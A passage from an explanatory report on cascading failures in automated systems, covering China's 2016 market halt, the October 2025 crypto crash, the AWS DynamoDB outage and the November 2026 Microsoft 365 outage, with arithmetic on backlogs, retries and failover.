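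The pauses may have driven away the firms that quote prices for the iShares fund, or those firms may have left first and caused the pauses. Cornerstone called its work exploratory and didn't test which came first. Other evidence suggests that the halts alone didn't cause the volatility. InvestmentNews notes that a large fund tracking Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, even though all the Nasdaq shares had opened on time. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no pause.

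### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A move of 5 percent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent stopped it for the rest of the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports when each level triggered.

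| | Monday, January 4 | Thursday, January 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent halt | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| 7 percent halt | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On January 7, investors could trade for only about 13 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to trade before it and so make it more likely. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. Investors who need to sell would normally spread their sales over time, but they sell sooner if a halt might prevent them from selling later.

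Suppose an investor has to sell today, and being unable to sell until tomorrow would cost 5 percent of the value of the shares. Selling everything at once, instead of gradually, costs an extra 1 percent. Selling at once is cheaper on average if the chance of a halt that lasts the rest of the day exceeds 20 percent. Each investor who sells at once also pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely for everyone else. If the halt lasts only 15 minutes and being unable to sell during it costs 0.5 percent, selling gradually is always cheaper.

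On this reasoning, China's rule was badly designed. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of about two percentage points would close the market for the day, compared with 13 points in the United States. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) also thought the trigger levels were too low and too close together. The American market-wide halt was triggered on four days in March 2020, and the index did not reach the second level on any of them.

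Jian and colleagues tested the theory on second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index neared a trigger, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, but prices were no more likely to fall from one moment to the next and ordinary volatility didn't rise. Demand to trade immediately also rose, while the supply of offers stayed about the same. The distance to the would-be trigger made no significant difference to the chance of a jump in a comparison period before the rule existed, which included a fall large enough to have triggered it. That comparison is the best evidence for a magnet effect in China, but it includes only two days with halts.

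Earlier studies, mostly of price limits on single shares, also had conflicting results. Jian and colleagues cite three that found no magnet effect and several that did, including one of the New York market in October 1997. Researchers using intraday data from the four days China's circuit breaker was in force also reported no effect.

Shares might have fallen even without the halt. After the 2015 crash, China had banned large shareholders from selling, and the ban was due to expire on January 8 (Monash Lens, *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders*, 2016). Some analysts expected more than a trillion yuan of sales, which gave anyone who believed them a reason to sell that week. The regulator's spokesman, quoted in Fortune, said that the halt wasn't the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) also concluded that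 the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed the adjustment of prices. The case against China's rule is therefore stronger than the case that the magnet effect caused the crash.

### A market with no common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges. Each exchange has its own system of halts or none at all, according to *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a commentary by the law firm Seward & Kissel. On October 10, 2025, after news about tariffs, prices fell sharply in about half an hour. Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of traders' positions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). The total was probably higher. *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026) treats $19 billion as a lower bound because exchanges limit how many of these closures they publish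 each second, according to the website Proof of Talk.

Most of the positions were in perpetual futures, which follow the price of a coin and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) explains how exchanges close these positions. A trader who deposits $1,000 can hold a position worth $10,000, and a price fall of 10 percent would wipe out the deposit. The exchange therefore automatically sells, or liquidates, the position once the price has fallen by, say, 9 percent. If the price drops 12 percent before the sale goes through, the position has lost $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short.

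Exchanges keep insurance funds for such losses. When those run out, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side, starting with those who have the highest combination of profit and borrowing. Hyperliquid, an exchange whose transactions are public, closed about $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that it took between $45 million and $51.7 million more profit from the winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that the closures were especially concentrated between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. Published rules, not AI, determined which positions to close. The rules didn't require human review, and nobody could have reviewed the decisions in time.

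The obvious explanation is a chain reaction, in which each forced sale lowers the price and sets off more forced sales. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, measured its loop gain on Hyperliquid with the formula

loop gain = price fall per dollar of forced selling × further forced selling per unit of price fall

The measured loop gain stayed between about 0.1 and 0.2 for most of the crash, far below 1. Forced sales on the open market came to $644 million in the first half hour and $89 million in the next 15 hours. A chain reaction within the first half hour would not show up in these totals, but the loop gain for that half hour was low, at 0.195.

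Part of the reason is that Hyperliquid's backstop took over 63 percent of the forced sales without putting them on the open market. In the worst minute, it absorbed $576 million of the $641 million in forced sales. This buffer worked at machine speed, but it limited the fall in prices more than it limited losses, which the exchange passed on to the winning traders.

Garcia Seuma studied one exchange, so the measurement leaves out any loop that runs through prices on the others. It still suggests that a low loop gain doesn't make a system safe. The booksellers' loop gain was 1.27, yet they harmed nobody. In the crypto crash, a huge first shock hit thousands of traders with similar positions, and buyers disappeared. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* found that the best available offers for Bitcoin shrank by more than 90 percent on major exchanges.

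Binance, the largest exchange, said in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025) that its core trading systems had worked normally, though some parts of the platform had failed briefly after 21:18. Prices were lowest between 21:20 and 21:21. Some coins briefly fell much further on Binance because the only remaining buy orders were old, a few from 2019, and these had the same effect as the one-cent stub quotes of 2010. From 21:36, three assets used as collateral lost their usual value on Binance, which set off more liquidations. Binance paid about $283 million to the traders affected. It has an interest in blaming the wider market, but the timing supports its claim that the collateral problem didn't start the crash.

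A common halt might have helped, since prices partly recovered and some traders could have used the time to add collateral. But if one exchange stops and others keep trading, its customers' losses can grow while nobody can close their positions. A halt would have to cover every major exchange to avoid this, and no authority can order that.

A related problem with liquidation is that it responds to a falling price by selling. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested limits on language models that trade shares in a simulated market. When the limits sold an agent's holdings during a crash that had begun elsewhere, the price collapsed in all 150 runs. The paper recommends limits that stop an agent from trading but leave its holdings alone. It also recommends enforcing them with a simple rule outside the language model, because the model is too slow. Even with these limits, a fake headline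 caused crashes in 6 percent of runs with 400 agents, because the agents sold before any of them had lost money.

Stricter limits also caused more false alarms. With a sensitive trigger, the rule caused 2.4 halts in an ordinary hour among 400 agents built on Google's Gemini. A less sensitive trigger reduced this to 1.5. Agents built on DeepSeek's model set off fewer halts, so a company that switched models might have to choose its threshold again.

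### Auctions that remove the reward for speed

Halts interrupt a market after something has gone wrong. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, proposed a permanent change to how markets operate. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so a trader who reacts to news a fraction of a second before anyone else can take an out-of-date offer before its owner cancels it. The economists found that price differences between the E-mini and SPY typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Firms had spent heavily to capture these differences sooner, but the profit from a typical difference had hardly changed.

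Under their proposal, frequent batch auctions, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to other traders. It then finds the single price at which supply equals demand and makes all the trades at that price. Unfilled orders can wait for the next auction. Suppose one trader learns of news 0.1 milliseconds before another. In a continuous market, the faster trader can win every race to act on the news. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, the lead matters only if an auction closes during that 0.1 milliseconds, which happens about one time in a thousand. Otherwise, both traders can enter the same auction and compete on price.

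In *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas compared batch auctions with continuous trading in a laboratory market where people could pay for a faster connection. Under batch auctions, participants spent less on speed, trading cost less, and temporary shocks disturbed the market less. Most real exchanges have not adopted batch auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to hold an auction every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

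Batch auctions would not have stopped Knight's router, which would have sent its unwanted orders to one auction after another. They also don't lower the gain of a feedback loop. With ten auctions a second and one cycle per auction, a loop like the booksellers' could still multiply a price by more than 13,000 in four seconds. Batch auctions do let a firm spend a few milliseconds checking an order without losing a race to a rival that skips the check. That is enough time for a simple rule, but a language model usually takes longer. An exchange would need intervals of several seconds to give AI agents time to reason about each trade, and every other trader would have to wait too.

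## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Unlike an exchange, which can suspend trading while people look for a fault, a cloud provider (a company that rents servers and software to other companies) can't suspend its service without causing an outage. Late on October 19, 2025, two programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the leading cloud provider, interfered with each other and erased the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. The disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours and affected thousands of sites and apps. According to Reuters, cited in CU Boulder's *AWS down* (2025), it was the biggest internet disruption since the failure at the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike in 2024.

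The programs were conventional automation. AWS reported no AI agent in the outage, and nothing connects it to Amazon's AI coding agents. The outage is relevant because several automated controllers, each doing a sensible job independently, together produced a result that nobody intended. Companies that use AI agents to manage their systems create similar arrangements.

### How an old plan emptied an address record

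A program connecting to DynamoDB first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts names into the numerical addresses of machines. In AWS's Northern Virginia region, hundreds of load balancers, which divide requests among servers, share DynamoDB's traffic. AWS adds, repairs and rebalances this equipment constantly, so it uses software to keep the address records current.

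AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the two parts of the software that updates DynamoDB's address records. The Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan listing which ones to use and what share of traffic each should get. The Enactors copy the latest plan into the address records. One Enactor could have done all the work, but AWS ran three, in separate data-center zones, so that updates would continue if a machine or a zone failed.

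An Enactor had to hold a lock on a set of records before changing it. If another Enactor held the lock, it waited and tried again. The DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained in a talk, available as Kazuya's transcript *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that such delays normally fall evenly on all three. That night one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind. The accident then took four steps:

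1. The delayed Enactor had checked at the start of its work that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address record, that check was out of date.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner had written many newer plans, and a second Enactor had applied one of them to every record.
3. The delayed Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor began a routine clean-up, which deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied. The old plan was now in use, and the clean-up deleted it.

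Anyone who looked up DynamoDB's address now got an empty answer. The next plan should have repaired the record soon, but another safeguard prevented this. With every update, the Enactors also saved a pointer to the previous plan so that an operator could restore it. The software made both changes or neither. Because the previous plan no longer existed, the software could not save the pointer, and every update failed.

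The blog post *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (Hochstein, 2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer. AWS had added all five to make the system more reliable, which makes the outage a clear example of Perrow's objection to safeguards. It also fits the definition of a normal accident better than Knight Capital's accident does, because Knight had skipped an ordinary check on an installation, while AWS's engineers had considered what would happen if an Enactor applied an old plan but had not anticipated one so old.

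The fault was also hard to find by testing. Howard said a test might run a million times without producing the sequence of events that caused the outage. Afterward, engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description that a computer can search for forbidden states. They found that the original design was sound and later changes had introduced the fault, so a model built at the design stage would not have caught it. Checking the plan's age again at the moment of writing probably would have prevented the accident, but this remedy is much easier to see in hindsight.

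### Two and a half hours to repair the record

Times in the table are Pacific.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers identify the record as the cause |
| 1:15 AM | A temporary fix reconnects some internal services |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the record |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers slow incoming work and start restarting the software that manages servers |
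| 5:28 AM | That software regains control of all its servers |
| 6:21 AM | A backlog delays network settings for new servers |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover between zones |
| 10:36 AM | New servers start and connect normally |
| 2:20 PM | The main disruption ends |

New connections to DynamoDB failed immediately, so there was no time to respond before the failure took effect. The system had some slack elsewhere, since virtual servers already running kept running and customers with copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies.

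Engineers took 50 minutes to find the cause, partly because an unrelated network fault began in the same minute, as the AWS engineer Gavin McCullagh explains in Gergely Orosz's *How AWS deals with a major outage* (2025). An automated diagnosis tool detected that both problems had started together and flagged the network as the likely cause, which it usually would be. The responders worked on the network until 12:26, then split into two groups, one of which investigated DynamoDB. Howard's team had hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that directly identified the cause.

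At Three Mile Island, too, a reasonable first diagnosis and a flood of alarms delayed the correct diagnosis. The same coincidence could have misled an AI agent that investigates alerts. The agent could also have investigated DynamoDB separately from the start if AWS had set it up to pursue more than one explanation.

The repair took another 107 minutes. The Enactors had been so reliable that the team had never had to overwrite these records by hand, and many of its emergency tools were designed for use with a working Enactor. Engineers first forced the correct addresses into AWS's internal network, which restored some of the tools they needed. They then stopped the automation, deleted the broken pointer and replaced it with one to a backup plan that AWS had stored for rollback.

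### Why recovery outlasted the fault

Almost twelve of the outage's fourteen and a half hours came after engineers had restored the record. The first delay was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software holds a lease, or temporary right of control, on each physical machine and renews it with a check every few minutes. The check needed DynamoDB, so leases expired during the night and AWS could not start new virtual servers on more and more machines.

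When DynamoDB returned, the management software tried to establish new leases across the region. It had so many to establish that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established recovery procedure. After trying several other remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted selected machines that ran the management software, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every physical machine had a lease again.

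New virtual servers then began to start, but each needed network settings before it could communicate. The system that distributes those settings had hours of delayed changes to send, and by 6:21 it had fallen behind, so a server could start and still be unable to connect to anything.

This backlog disrupted a third system, AWS's network load balancers, which use regular health checks to find failing machines and take them out of service. New machines whose network settings hadn't fully arrived failed some checks and passed others, so the software kept removing and restoring them. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which took capacity in whole zones out of service. Some applications no longer had enough machines to carry their load, a problem that also arose in the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026.

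The software treated a failed check as proof that a machine was broken, much as the crew at Three Mile Island trusted the indicator light. Engineers ended the connection errors at 9:36 by turning off automatic failover, which returned the working machines to service. They spent the early afternoon removing the limits on incoming work. Some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, did not get their systems back until 4:05 the next morning.

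People ended each stage of the AWS outage by slowing, restarting or switching off the automation, whereas in the flash crash an automatic pause helped stop the fall in futures.

### How long a backlog takes to clear

Some of the delay would have occurred even if all the software had worked perfectly. Suppose a system normally uses a fraction *ρ* of its capacity, then stops for *T* hours while work keeps arriving. The backlog is *ρT* hours of work at full capacity. Once the system restarts, new work still takes up *ρ* of its capacity, leaving 1 − *ρ* for the backlog, so

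time to clear the backlog = *ρT* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

DynamoDB was unreachable for about 2.6 hours. For a system that had stopped for that long, the formula gives these recovery times:

| Normal use of capacity | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 hours |
| 80% | About 10 hours |
| 95% | About 49 hours |

AWS's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* gives the rule of thumb that after an hour's outage, catching up takes another hour at double the normal capacity. Spare capacity is slack, and a company that runs its equipment close to the limit has little of it left for recovery. By the same calculation, going from 80 to 95 percent of capacity gets less than a fifth more work from the same machines but makes recovery almost five times as long.

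A queue acts as a buffer, but it can also build up a surge of work that the next step must handle later. The AWS article warns that queues meant to keep a service available can greatly lengthen its recovery, and that some of the work may finish too late to be useful.

The formula would give AWS's actual recovery time of about twelve hours at 82 percent utilization, but this match is little evidence that the formula describes the recovery. Several systems recovered one after another, and the lease system made no progress until engineers intervened. The formula assumes that every hour of work removes an hour of backlog, which is false when jobs time out.

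A server can be fully busy without giving any client an answer. Suppose it handles ten requests a second and its clients wait up to 60 seconds. If 900 requests are in the queue, a new one will wait 90 seconds. The client gives up after 60 and sends the request again, adding a second copy to the back of the queue. Thirty seconds later, the server processes the original request for a client that is no longer waiting for it.

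In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this on a server running a language model. Requests normally took up 60 percent of its capacity. A 107-second burst left a backlog that would take 182 seconds to clear at full capacity. With only 40 percent of capacity to spare, the server should have cleared it in 455 seconds. When clients did not retry, service recovered after 480 to 540 seconds, close to the prediction.

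Zhang and Wang then had clients give up on each attempt after 120 seconds and make up to four attempts in all. None of the requests sent in the 12 minutes after the burst got an answer, so clients made all four attempts and the load rose from 60 percent to 240 percent. The server was completing work at more than 95 percent of its capacity, but it finished requests after the clients had given up on them. After a smaller burst that left only 54 seconds of work, service recovered despite the retries. The formula holds roughly while the wait is shorter than the timeout, but once the wait is longer, the backlog may never clear.

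### Failures that sustain themselves

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. The trigger may be a burst of requests, a power cut or a faulty update. A feedback loop then keeps the system overloaded. For example, timeouts cause retries, which cause more timeouts.

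*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. These failures include at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and engineers usually had to reject some incoming work to recover.

Their model gives a load below which a metastable failure cannot happen:

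safe load = normal capacity ÷ the most that the feedback can multiply the load

If clients make at most four attempts and nothing else adds load or reduces capacity, the safe load is 25 percent of capacity. Above that, the system is vulnerable, and whether it fails depends on the size and length of the trigger. Zhang and Wang's server, running at 60 percent of capacity, survived the small burst but not the large one.

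Companies knowingly run vulnerable systems because the alternative is expensive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, could handle 90 percent of requests and let the service accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database gets ten times the load it can handle and may be too overloaded to supply the answers that would refill the cache.

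Aleksey Charapko, who worked on both papers, said in Payette's *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage* (2025) that he would not be surprised if the October outage was partly metastable. The lease system's failure fits the definition well, since the system stayed stuck for almost two hours after DynamoDB had recovered. The empty address record does not fit it, because it involved no overload.

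This makes it harder to say whether anyone had foreseen the accident. According to Charapko, AWS has a team dedicated to metastable failures. Five months before the outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025), a paper hosted on Amazon's research site, proposed models for predicting when a service is vulnerable to them. But the engineers on duty had no procedure for the system in which the failure occurred.

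### AI agents as a source of load

An AI agent calls a language model repeatedly during a task, and each call includes the whole record of the task so far. The server keeps its earlier calculations in memory to avoid repeating them. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, found that this makes servers for agents prone to metastable failure even when no client retries.

The experiment consisted of 12 pairs of test runs with simulated agent sessions. Both runs in a pair had the same ordinary load, but one also got five minutes of extra sessions. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded until the end, 70 minutes after the burst. In two pairs both runs degraded, and in one neither did. A typical degraded run did less than half as much work as before, while more than 100 unfinished sessions piled up.

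The cause was a feedback loop between delay and memory. When the server slowed down, sessions took longer, so more of them were open at once. Their records no longer fit in memory, and the server discarded each one before the agent's next call. It then had to recalculate the whole record, which took about 2 seconds in the middle of a session instead of 0.15 and slowed the server further. Huang and Liu calculated that the backlog could not have shrunk until the rate of new sessions fell to little more than a third of its usual level.

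Limiting new sessions restored only one of seven failed runs. Suspending some of the running sessions restored all seven within six minutes, because the remaining sessions fit in memory again. AWS's engineers had similarly needed to clear the existing queues as well as slow new work. The tests used a single server and artificial sessions, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how often it causes problems in practice.

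Agents may also retry more than ordinary software does, though the evidence is mixed. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that agents built on Gemini 3 Flash that chose one step at a time repeated an identical tool call in 30 to 45 percent of tasks on two sets of questions, compared with less than 6 percent for agents that planned all their steps beforehand. The figure for step-by-step agents rose to 66.9 percent when the search tool returned only its top result. However, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that deliberately breaking tools did not significantly change how many calls agents made. Many switched to another tool or stopped, though one agent tried the same broken tool 12 times in a row.

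Retries multiply through layers of software, as *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) explains, so counting only one agent's calls understates the load. If an agent tries a service four times, and the code library it uses makes three attempts each time, the service gets 12 requests. If that service also makes three attempts to reach a database, the database gets 36. The agent's retries add a new layer to the ones engineers have already built in.

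Many agents may also retry together. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of failures in services that use several model providers, describes agents that all wait the same fixed time after an error and then overwhelm the provider as it recovers. It includes a simulation of 100 agents switching simultaneously to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If each agent retried once a second, together they would send 6,000 requests a minute. The catalog recommends that agents wait longer after each failure and vary the wait randomly so that they don't all retry at once.

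An agent's retries can also spread a fault from one service to another. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) observes that a failed tool call can lead an agent to diagnose the problem and try again, which adds calls to the language model and lengthens the record it has to process. A broken file system could add load to a model provider that has no other connection to it.

Limits on retries work, but they can interfere with one another. Zhang and Wang tested a budget that refused retries once they exceeded 10 percent of first attempts. It restored service but left about half of the requests from the burst unanswered. Connecting each retry to the work already under way for the same request also restored service and answered every request, though some late. When they also canceled work as soon as a client gave up, this destroyed the work that the retry was about to join, and service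 did not return. As with the Enactors, two sensible safeguards failed in combination. Waiting ten seconds before canceling solved the problem.

### What Amazon changed

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors in every region, which froze the address records. This was safe for a while because DynamoDB rarely needs new capacity at short notice. Engineers had fixed the fault by October 22, and the corrected automation was running everywhere by October 28.

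At this stage, Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, helped the engineers search the logs. It identified a failure that turned out to be an effect of the fault, but this led them to the right part of the record. It also helped them build the formal model and compare it with the code in use, and it found the differences that had led to the fault. Howard thought the tool was very useful but that people still had to judge its findings. The engineers had time to do this because the service was already working again.

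AWS is also reconsidering how fast its automation needs to be. Most new plans came from routine changes in capacity that could have waited hours, and Howard said that with fewer plans the fault would never have come to light. One option is a slow route for routine changes and a fast one for emergencies, but an emergency route that nobody uses daily may not work when needed. AWS is also dividing DynamoDB into separate cells, each with its own address management, so that one bad update can't affect a whole region.

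For EC2, AWS promised to test the process for recovering leases and to limit new network changes according to how many are already waiting. For its network load balancers, it promised a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

A hypothetical service has 100 machines and needs 70 to carry its load, and its health checks report that 60 are broken. If the reports are false and the software removes all 60, the remaining 40 can handle at most 57 percent of requests. A limit of 20 machines removed at once would leave 80, enough to answer every request. If the reports are true, the limit leaves 40 broken machines in service alongside 40 working ones, and about half of requests succeed instead of 57 percent. The limit prevents an outage when the health checks are wrong, and only slightly reduces the share of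 requests that succeed when they are right. It would work the same way on an AI agent with permission to shut down servers, whatever reasons the agent gave.

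## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

AWS's limit on failover guards against health checks that wrongly report working machines as broken. In Microsoft's outage a year later, servers really had stopped responding, and the software that moved their traffic elsewhere overloaded the servers that still worked. Many customers of Microsoft 365, which provides email, documents and online meetings, lost their email for most of a day. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) dates the disruption from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 UTC the next day, though its severity varied by region and hour. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) describes an organization whose email began to return after nearly 18 hours.

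Microsoft denied that AI agents were responsible, and its explanation involves only conventional automation. The case is still relevant to AI agents that move work off failed machines, such as those Telstra has been testing.

### A hidden defect and three ordinary conditions

Requests to Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, pass through gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft updated these servers to fix an earlier problem. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report, explains that the update spread worldwide over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without trouble.

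The update contained a defect. Under certain heavy loads, many processes on a server tried to use the same locked resource at once, and requests piled up until the server stopped responding. Microsoft's load tests missed this because they used only older, weaker hardware, which was less susceptible to the defect even though weaker hardware would usually make a test harsher.

In its final report of November 20, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the company lists three conditions that triggered the defect together:

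- planned maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity;
- traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging service, had moved onto the Exchange Online gateways;
- North American traffic was at its peak.

Microsoft says that even the combination of all three was within normal limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. According to the preliminary report, nearly 14 percent of gateway capacity was out of service because of an unrelated issue from the day before, rather than maintenance.

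The Teams traffic had moved because of a safeguard. Microsoft ran two independent gateway systems of different designs so that Teams could switch if one had trouble. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams had a problem and switched to the system that also carried email. The extra load made the defect more likely to appear, and isolated servers in some regions began to fail.

When a gateway server stopped responding, traffic-management software sent that server's users to working servers, which then became more likely to fail in the same way. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateway servers were unresponsive. Gaps between blocks of servers in different regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault prevented this. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) also lists the failed containment among the causes.

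### The arithmetic of redistribution

When working servers share all the traffic equally,

load on each server = total traffic ÷ capacity still working

The figures below are invented. They describe a service with 100 identical servers and measure traffic by the number of servers it would keep fully busy.

| Situation | Traffic | Servers working | Load on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hours | 70 | 100 | 70% |
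| 14 servers are out for maintenance | 70 | 86 | 81% |
| Traffic also rises by 15 percent | 80.5 | 86 | 94% |
| Seven more servers fail | 80.5 | 79 | 102% |

At 94 percent load, the service still works. After seven more failures, the remaining servers are overloaded. If the overload makes another one fail, the load on the rest rises to 103 percent, and each later failure adds more than the one before. When 40 servers are left, the load is 201 percent.

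A hidden defect lowers the load at which servers fail. If it makes them hang at 90 percent instead of 100, the cascade starts at the third row, before any other server has broken. An engineer who believed the limit was 100 percent would have seen a busy service with a little spare capacity.

The same figures show how the defect could stay hidden for months. Suppose Teams and the peak hours each supply half of the extra traffic. Maintenance combined with either one puts the load at 87.5 percent, and the two together without maintenance put it at 80.5 percent. The load passes 90 percent only when all three conditions coincide.

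Restarting servers may not help. With 80 of the 100 servers down, the other 20 face four times the work they can handle, so a restarted server soon hangs too. Even restarting all 86 available servers at once would fail, because the load would return to 94 percent. Engineers would first have to cut traffic to the full capacity of about 77 servers, or bring at least four servers back from maintenance. Requests that had piled up during the outage would raise the load further.

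### Why undoing a recent change was no help

By 19:20 UTC, three hours after the first high-priority alert, Microsoft's engineers had worked out that many servers were missing and their load had shifted to the others, and that overall traffic hadn't grown. By 22:00 they had restarted many servers, tried to bypass the components they suspected and changed the settings or software on some machines, but none of this had worked.

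Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna wrote that returning servers "were immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic," in a post quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). The same kind of self-sustaining overload had delayed AWS's recovery. Tsai's *Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces a status message in which Microsoft describes a more cautious attempt. The message says the company isolated and restarted some of the equipment, then let traffic back in to see whether it stayed up before doing the same more widely.

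Engineers often begin by reversing the latest change, as Knight Capital's did. In this outage, the harmful change was more than three months old and had long run normally, so engineers had little reason to suspect it. Removing it would also have removed the fix it contained.

The more recent changes were the maintenance and the switch by Teams. Reversing either one before the cascade might have lowered the load enough to prevent it, but would have achieved little once most of the servers were down. In the invented example, sending the Teams traffic elsewhere would still leave the last 20 servers with a load nearly four times their capacity.

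The time margin was negative when measured from the first alert. The gateways lost more than 80 percent of their servers in less than two hours, but engineers needed three hours to find what was driving the load and could not begin an effective repair until then. The isolated failures after the Teams switch had given up to 15 hours of warning. Tane wants AI agents to investigate weak signals like these, and a read-only agent might have connected the failing servers with the new traffic. An agent that only restarted each failing server could have hidden the pattern from the engineers.

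### What depended on the gateways

The outage also disrupted Teams, file storage, the security service Defender, and Intune, which administrators use to manage an organization's devices. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, failed as well. A company that relied on Copilot to help during an outage would have lost it when it was most useful. Organizations that use AI agents for emergencies therefore need to know whether the agents depend on the systems they are supposed to help repair.

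Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, reports that the outage blocked chlorine alerts at a German theme park hotel, where the gas injured 15 guests. The engineers responsible for Microsoft's gateways could hardly have foreseen that a fault there would play a part in an accident at a hotel.

Ordinary email had more slack. Business messages waited in queues, and Microsoft eventually delivered all of them, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired instead. Queues work well for messages that can wait a day, but not for urgent ones such as gas alarms.

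The outage weakened other safeguards. Defender was slower to remove malicious emails after delivery, and some users who clicked on a protected link could skip the security check. Microsoft's first notice to customers came about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began, and the company plans to improve its automatic notices by the end of 2026. The company declared an internal "Code Red" after the outage (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage*).

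### Whether it was a normal accident

The outage closely fits Perrow's definition of a normal accident. The July update, the Teams service and the regional barriers all failed, and they interacted through servers that Teams normally didn't use. Maintenance and peak traffic, which weren't failures, added the rest of the load. The system was also tightly coupled, because each failed server immediately passed its work to another.

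Safeguards and repairs carried the failure from one step to the next, as Perrow would expect. The July update was a repair, the second gateway system was a backup, and redistribution is meant to keep users connected when a server breaks. Kelly Yeh, who runs a company that sells Microsoft's products, says in Millward's *Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) that failover should have protected customers. Failover did operate, but it spread the overload. On ordinary days it presumably hides many single-server failures from users.

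Microsoft had foreseen cascades in general and had built barriers against failures spreading between regions, but the particular route through a July update, a Teams problem and a maintenance job was new. The load tests are a stronger reason than these barriers to call the outage an avoidable mistake, because testing on current hardware might have exposed the defect.

Even so, the case supports Perrow better than Knight Capital's does. Nobody at Knight checked an installation, whereas Microsoft tested its update, released it gradually and had three months of good results. More testing would have lowered the risk, but engineers can't test every combination of hardware, traffic and spare capacity. Every combination they saw in those three months was safe.

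### The ground stop and the rest of the week

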